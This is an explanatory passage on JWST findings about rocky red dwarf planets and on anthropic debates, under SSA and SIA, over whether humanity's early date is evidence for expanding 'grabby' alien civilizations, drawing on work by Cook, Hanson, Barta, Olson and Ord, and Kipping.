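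Early direct evidence from the James Webb Space Telescope is broadly consistent with rocky red dwarf planets lacking thick atmospheres, according to *Detecting atmospheres in the presence of stellar contamination* (2026). Petersen reports in *JWST Studies a Dark and Airless Super-Earth* (2026) that one of these planets, LHS 3844 b, is dark and airless. But many of the planets observed so far are too hot for life as we know it, and cooler planets farther from their stars have a better chance of keeping their atmospheres.

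Results for the cooler planets are mixed. *Biosignature detectability on transiting habitable worlds with ELT/ANDES* (2026) summarizes the findings for two planets orbiting the red dwarf TRAPPIST-1. The data disfavor a cloud-free, Earth-like atmosphere on planet d, but planet e could still have an atmosphere made mostly of nitrogen. Starspots and flares make such measurements difficult. At TRAPPIST-1, they change the signal about ten times as much as an atmosphere would, according to *Exploration of Exoplanet Atmospheres with the James Webb Space Telescope* (2026).

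In July 2026 astronomers announced the first atmosphere found on a rocky planet in the habitable zone, the range of distances from a star where liquid water is possible. They detected helium on LHS 1140 b, which orbits a red dwarf, as Anderson reports in *1st atmosphere detected on Earth-like, habitable-zone world* (2026). Helium isn't a sign of life, but the discovery shows that a temperate planet can keep some atmosphere near such a star, which counts against excluding every red dwarf planet for lack of air. The Webb telescope can study only six known rocky planets in habitable zones, according to *Veiled in Starlight* (2026), so the sample will stay small for now.

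## Whether our early date is evidence for grabby civilizations

Even if humans did appear early, inferring that grabby civilizations exist requires a further argument. How strongly our date supports a deadline set by such civilizations depends on whom we compare ourselves with, and philosophers disagree about that.

Two hypothetical universes seem equally likely before we consider our date. In the deadline universe, ten civilizations like ours appear early, and grabby civilizations then fill all of space. In the open universe, no civilization expands, and 1,000 civilizations like ours appear, ten of them early and 990 late. All these civilizations have the same population, and we find that we are early.

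Under the self-sampling assumption (SSA), we reason as if we were randomly selected from all the observers who actually exist in some group, called the reference class. If that class is everyone in a civilization at our stage, the chance of being early is 100% in the deadline universe and 1% in the open one, so our early date favors the deadline universe by 100 to 1.

Under the self-indication assumption (SIA), we reason as if we were a random member of all possible observers, so we give more weight to a universe with more observers like us. The open universe has 100 times as many civilizations at our stage, which exactly cancels the advantage our early date gives the deadline universe. Both universes contain ten early civilizations, so our date isn't evidence for either one.

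The choice of reference class matters just as much within SSA. If we leave out the late civilizations, perhaps because they live around red dwarfs, everyone in the class is early in both universes and the evidence disappears. If we include the members of grabby civilizations, and they are as numerous as a million civilizations like ours, the chance of being where we are in the deadline universe drops to about 1 in 100,000. Our date then favors the open universe by 1,000 to 1.

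*If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness* in effect treats us as a random sample from all civilizations at our stage, which is the version of SSA in which the argument works.

### Cook's replication

Tristan Cook's 2022 report for the Center on Long-Term Risk, *Replicating and extending the grabby aliens model*, tests the argument with a full Bayesian calculation. It has eight uncertain quantities:

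- the number of hard steps
- their average difficulty
- the time that easier steps use up
- the chance of passing any one-off obstacles
- the longest time a planet can stay habitable
- how hostile the early universe was to life
- the share of civilizations that become grabby
- their expansion speed

Cook used three sets of starting probabilities, or priors, which differ mainly in the number of hard steps. The middle one has a median of about one civilization per region the size of the observable universe. He then updated on the present date, on Earth's being about 4.5 billion years into a habitable period of 5.5 billion, and on the empty sky. Under SIA, each combination of values gains weight according to how many civilizations match ours. Under SSA, it gains weight according to the share of the reference class that matches. The results for the chance that we are alone in the observable universe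 are:

| Prior | SIA | SSA, civilizations at our stage | SSA, all observers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bullish (median of 0 hard steps) | below 0.1% | 64% | 68% |
| Balanced (median of 1) | below 0.1% | 85% | 89% |
| Bearish (median of 3) | below 0.1% | 92% | 95% |

The calculation in the middle column uses the same rule and class as Hanson and colleagues but supports the opposite conclusion, because short planet lifetimes or few hard steps would also make our date ordinary, and Cook's priors give those possibilities a lot of weight.

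Cook also describes the world that made our situation most likely among a million random draws. It has five hard steps, no life around red dwarfs, and about 7,000 grabby civilizations in each region the size of the observable universe. About 2.5% of civilizations like ours become grabby. The grabby ones expand at 80% of the speed of light and already hold 22% of space. That 22% comes from a single world, not an average, but it is not far from the 29% that the grabby model's formula gives for an empty sky at that speed with five steps. SSA still favors our being alone, because worlds like this one have a low prior probability.

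### The dispute over hard steps

Cook traces the disagreement to the number of hard steps. Hanson and colleagues estimate this number from Earth's timetable, comparing us with life on planets that last about as long as ours, but then judge our earliness against life on all planets. Cook argues that using either comparison throughout would undermine the case for a deadline. If we compare ourselves only with life on planets like Earth, three to eight hard steps fit well, but we aren't especially early, because star formation is ending and nearly all such life will appear within about 50 billion years. If we compare ourselves with life on all planets, and some of those planets last very long, finding ourselves on a short-lived one favors a single hard step.

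Hanson replies in *Cook's Critique of Our Earliness Argument* that the last result holds only without a deadline. The longest planet lifetime Cook allows is 4,000 times the shortest. With two hard steps, the longest-lived planets would be 4,000², or 16 million, times as likely as the shortest-lived to produce a civilization (the post mistakenly gives eight million). Hanson argues that a deadline removes this whole effect because it removes the extra time. The only remaining effect is that the share of planets that are short-lived falls by a factor of ten for every hundredfold increase in the maximum lifetime.

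He also objects to Cook's priors. Cook's median for the longest time a planet can stay habitable is about 10 billion years, while Hanson puts the median lifetime of actual planets at 5,000 billion. He argues that a calculation that nearly excludes long-lived planets can't show that such planets are incompatible with many hard steps.

Cook answered that a deadline removes less of the effect than Hanson thinks. If the universe became habitable 5 billion years after the Big Bang and the deadline falls at 20 billion, some planets still have 15 billion years, about three times as long as Earth took. With n hard steps, the extra time makes them 3ⁿ times as likely to produce a civilization, or 729 times for n = 6. In one of Cook's comparisons, a case with about 5,200 grabby civilizations by that date fit our situation 10,000 times worse than a similar case with too few civilizations to set a deadline.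 But he conceded that his priors had ignored biological reasons to expect several hard steps.

Hanson is right that a deadline removes most of the surprise. Without one, the factor for n = 6 would be 4,000⁶, or about 4 × 10²¹, instead of 729. Cook is also right that some surprise remains. It is the same problem as the Sun's youth, which a deadline can't explain. The two comparisons can be used together because the kind of planet we live on and the timing of life on it are separate pieces of evidence, but both have to count toward the estimate of n.

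The outcome therefore depends on how sure we are that long-lived planets can produce civilizations. Cook concludes that anyone certain they can should expect grabby civilizations, but his results only partly support this. In a run with broad priors and a maximum planet lifetime of at least 30 billion years, the chance that we are alone was 59%. It fell to 40% when he assumed only that we are not inside grabby territory, not also that we see no grabby civilizations.

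### The Doomsday argument and the missing observers

*The future of intelligence in the Universe* (Friederich and Wenmackers, 2023) objects that the inference has the same form as the Doomsday argument. About 100 billion people have lived so far. We would be surprisingly early among all humans if humanity had a long future with trillions of people, but not if it ended soon, so the Doomsday argument concludes that it will probably end soon. Most people suspect that this argument is flawed, and any flaw in it may also affect the argument for grabby civilizations.

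They take their diagnosis from the philosopher Dennis Dieks. Both arguments require us to start from a state of knowledge in which we know the general history of the universe but not our own place in it. Nobody has ever been in that state, so it is hard to say how probable a grabby future would have seemed. The conclusion depends heavily on that starting probability. If the deadline universe in the example had started at 1 in 1,000 instead of even odds, evidence favoring it by 100 to 1 would raise its probability to only 9%.

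Friederich and Wenmackers think the starting probability should be low because the scenario combines several assumptions: fast expansion, long survival, visible changes, suppression of new life and the power law. This is a fair reason not to infer a probability directly from our early date. But the assumptions don't all have to hold for most civilizations, since a few that expand can fill space, and the occupied fraction doesn't depend on visibility. The comparison with the Doomsday argument is harder to answer. Anyone who uses SSA to infer a deadline from our early date needs a reason not to infer humanity's early end in the same way. Switching to SIA cancels both the Doomsday argument and the argument from earliness, as in the example.

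Barta (2023), in *The Grabby Alien Observer Paradox*, questions the reference class, the set of observers we compare ourselves with. If grabby civilizations fill the universe, most observers should live inside them, so the reasoning that makes our early date surprising also makes it surprising that we don't live in one. We could restrict the class to observers on the planet where their civilization began, but Barta argues that if we can exclude grabby observers because we know we aren't among them, we can exclude red dwarf observers for the same reason, and then we aren't early.

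Barta considers several other ways to avoid this problem. Automated probes might spread without any observers aboard, expansion might destroy all observers, or grabby aliens might not be conscious. The first seems the most plausible, but it has to hold almost everywhere, because a civilization with a billion galaxies' worth of resources would outnumber us even if it used a tiny part of them to support observers.

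The AI model Claude found a similar effect in *Where is everybody?* (2026), an analysis commissioned by the Wharton professor Ethan Mollick. Claude simulated 2 million universes and kept those that fit the timing of life on Earth and the failure of searches for aliens. If we don't treat our existence as evidence, there is a 73% chance that we are alone in the Milky Way with nobody on the way here, a 16% chance that others arose but never spread, and an 11% chance that someone did spread. If we instead reason as a random person from all civilizations, the chance that we are alone falls to 54%, the chance that others arose but never spread rises to 45%, and the chance that someone spread falls to about 1%.

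Given these objections, our early date is evidence for grabby civilizations only if the reference class includes late civilizations around other stars but excludes the grabby civilizations themselves. Nobody has given a convincing independent reason for choosing exactly that class. Grabby civilizations could still exist even if our early date isn't evidence for them.

### What SIA implies

Under SIA, Cook's confidence that grabby civilizations exist comes from the extra weight SIA gives to universes where civilizations like ours are common, not from our being early. If civilizations are common and some of them expand, grabby civilizations exist.

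SIA also affects the other quantities in the model. In *Implications of a search for intergalactic civilizations on prior estimates*, Olson and Ord (2021) assume we know almost nothing about how often civilizations arise, so they give equal weight to every order of magnitude of that rate. SIA then divides the probability of each expansion speed s by s³, and the probability of each value of q, the share of civilizations that go on to expand, by q. It favors slow or rare expansion because that leaves more room for civilizations like ours. If we began with equal credence in speeds of 0.1c and 0.9c, we would end up 99.9% sure of the slower one.

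A perfect survey that found no expanding civilizations would exactly cancel the shift in our estimate of their speed, leaving us with the estimate we started with. The sky is empty only if no expansion has begun in our past light cone, and the size of that region doesn't depend on how fast civilizations expand. So under SIA, the empty sky doesn't show that grabby civilizations expand at more than half the speed of light, though it does if we instead give every origin rank equal weight.

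Their equations also give the occupied fraction. Its expected value is one half before a survey and s³/(1 + s³) after a perfect survey that finds nothing, where s is the expansion speed as a fraction of the speed of light. That gives 42% at 0.9c, 30% at 0.75c and 11% at 0.5c, slightly above the grabby model's 37%, 26% and 10% with n = 6. If every speed up to c was equally likely to begin with, the average is about 16%.

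The shift toward a low q is bad news for humanity, since one reason a civilization might fail to expand is that it dies out. No survey can reverse this shift; only our own successful expansion would. Olson and Ord suggest that spacecraft engineering could test this reasoning much sooner. If SIA is right, the highest practical speed for spacecraft should turn out to be disappointingly low, so steady progress toward very fast probes would be evidence against SIA.

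Kipping's constant-rate model gives a different figure. Its formula for the filled fraction at time t is

f = 1 − exp{−λ(t − t₀) − (4π/3)λNu³ ∫ [∫ dt″/a(t″)]³ dt′}.

Here λ is the rate at which a galaxy starts an expansion, N is the number of galaxies per unit volume, u is the expansion speed and a is the scale of the universe. The inner integral runs from t′, when an expansion begins, to t, and the outer integral covers every starting date since t₀. The first term in the exponent accounts for galaxies that start an expansion themselves, and the second accounts for galaxies reached by an expansion that started elsewhere.

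Even on Kipping's most lenient assumptions, with expansion starting 7.3 billion years after the Big Bang at 0.1c, half the universe would be full by now if one galaxy in 240,000 had produced an expanding civilization. This limits how common expansion can be only if we have reason to think most of space is still empty. As Kipping notes, an infinite universe that is 99.999% full still has gaps, and observers like us could only be in one of them. Under SSA, our existence in a gap is therefore little evidence about how full the rest is.

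For SIA, Kipping assumes that civilizations like ours arise in proportion to λ. Their number is then proportional to λe^(−κλ), where κ is everything in the exponent except λ. This number peaks at κλ = 1, when the universe is 63% full. The 63% figure is the value at the peak, not an average, and it doesn't account for the empty sky. With Olson and Ord's prior, the average without a survey is again one half.

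SIA makes grabby civilizations nearly certain only if we assume that expansion is possible, as Cook does by assuming that at least one civilization in a hundred becomes grabby. If there may instead be a barrier that stops every civilization from expanding, SIA strongly favors the barrier, because a universe without expansion has room for the most civilizations at our stage. In the example, SIA would favor a third universe with 1,000 early civilizations and no expansion over each of the other two by 100 to 1. Kipping argues that such a crowded universe conflicts with the lack of any sign of other civilizations, so something must be keeping the number of observers low. But the lack of signs is weak evidence against distant civilizations that are no more conspicuous than ours.

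### From existence to an expected share

If the grabby scenario has probability p, the expected occupied fraction is p times the fraction the model gives under that scenario. This leaves out the small amount of space that very rare expanding civilizations might occupy.

Suppose grabby civilizations expand at 0.75c, and let p be the probability that they exist. Under SSA, with civilizations at our stage as the reference class and Cook's balanced prior, p is at most 15%. If grabby civilizations exist but we see none in the sky, the grabby model puts the fraction of the universe they occupy at 26%, so the expected share is at most about 4%. Under SIA, if at least one civilization in a hundred expands, p is close to 1 and the expected share is about 30%. Most of the difference comes from p, because SSA and SIA give similar occupied fractions if grabby civilizations exist.

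People concerned with the long-term future use these models to judge how much would be lost if humanity never expanded. The share of the universe that others hold today matters much less here than how much of the space within our reach they will eventually take. We can affect only about 4.5% of the volume of the observable universe. Cook describes a world that someone who wants to maximize total welfare should give particular weight. In that world, a civilization from Earth ends up with about half the volume it could have filled alone. If others would use that space in ways we value, less is lost when we fail to expand, and if they wouldn't, conflict becomes a concern. Cook thinks this matters now mainly for the design of advanced AI, whose values could become fixed long before any contact. Believing that aliens are common doesn't settle how much weight to give them. A reader of Lukas Finnveden's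 2019 essay *Quantifying anthropic effects on the Fermi paradox* notes in a comment that, if total welfare is what counts, much of the expected value may still lie in futures where we and they hardly overlap.
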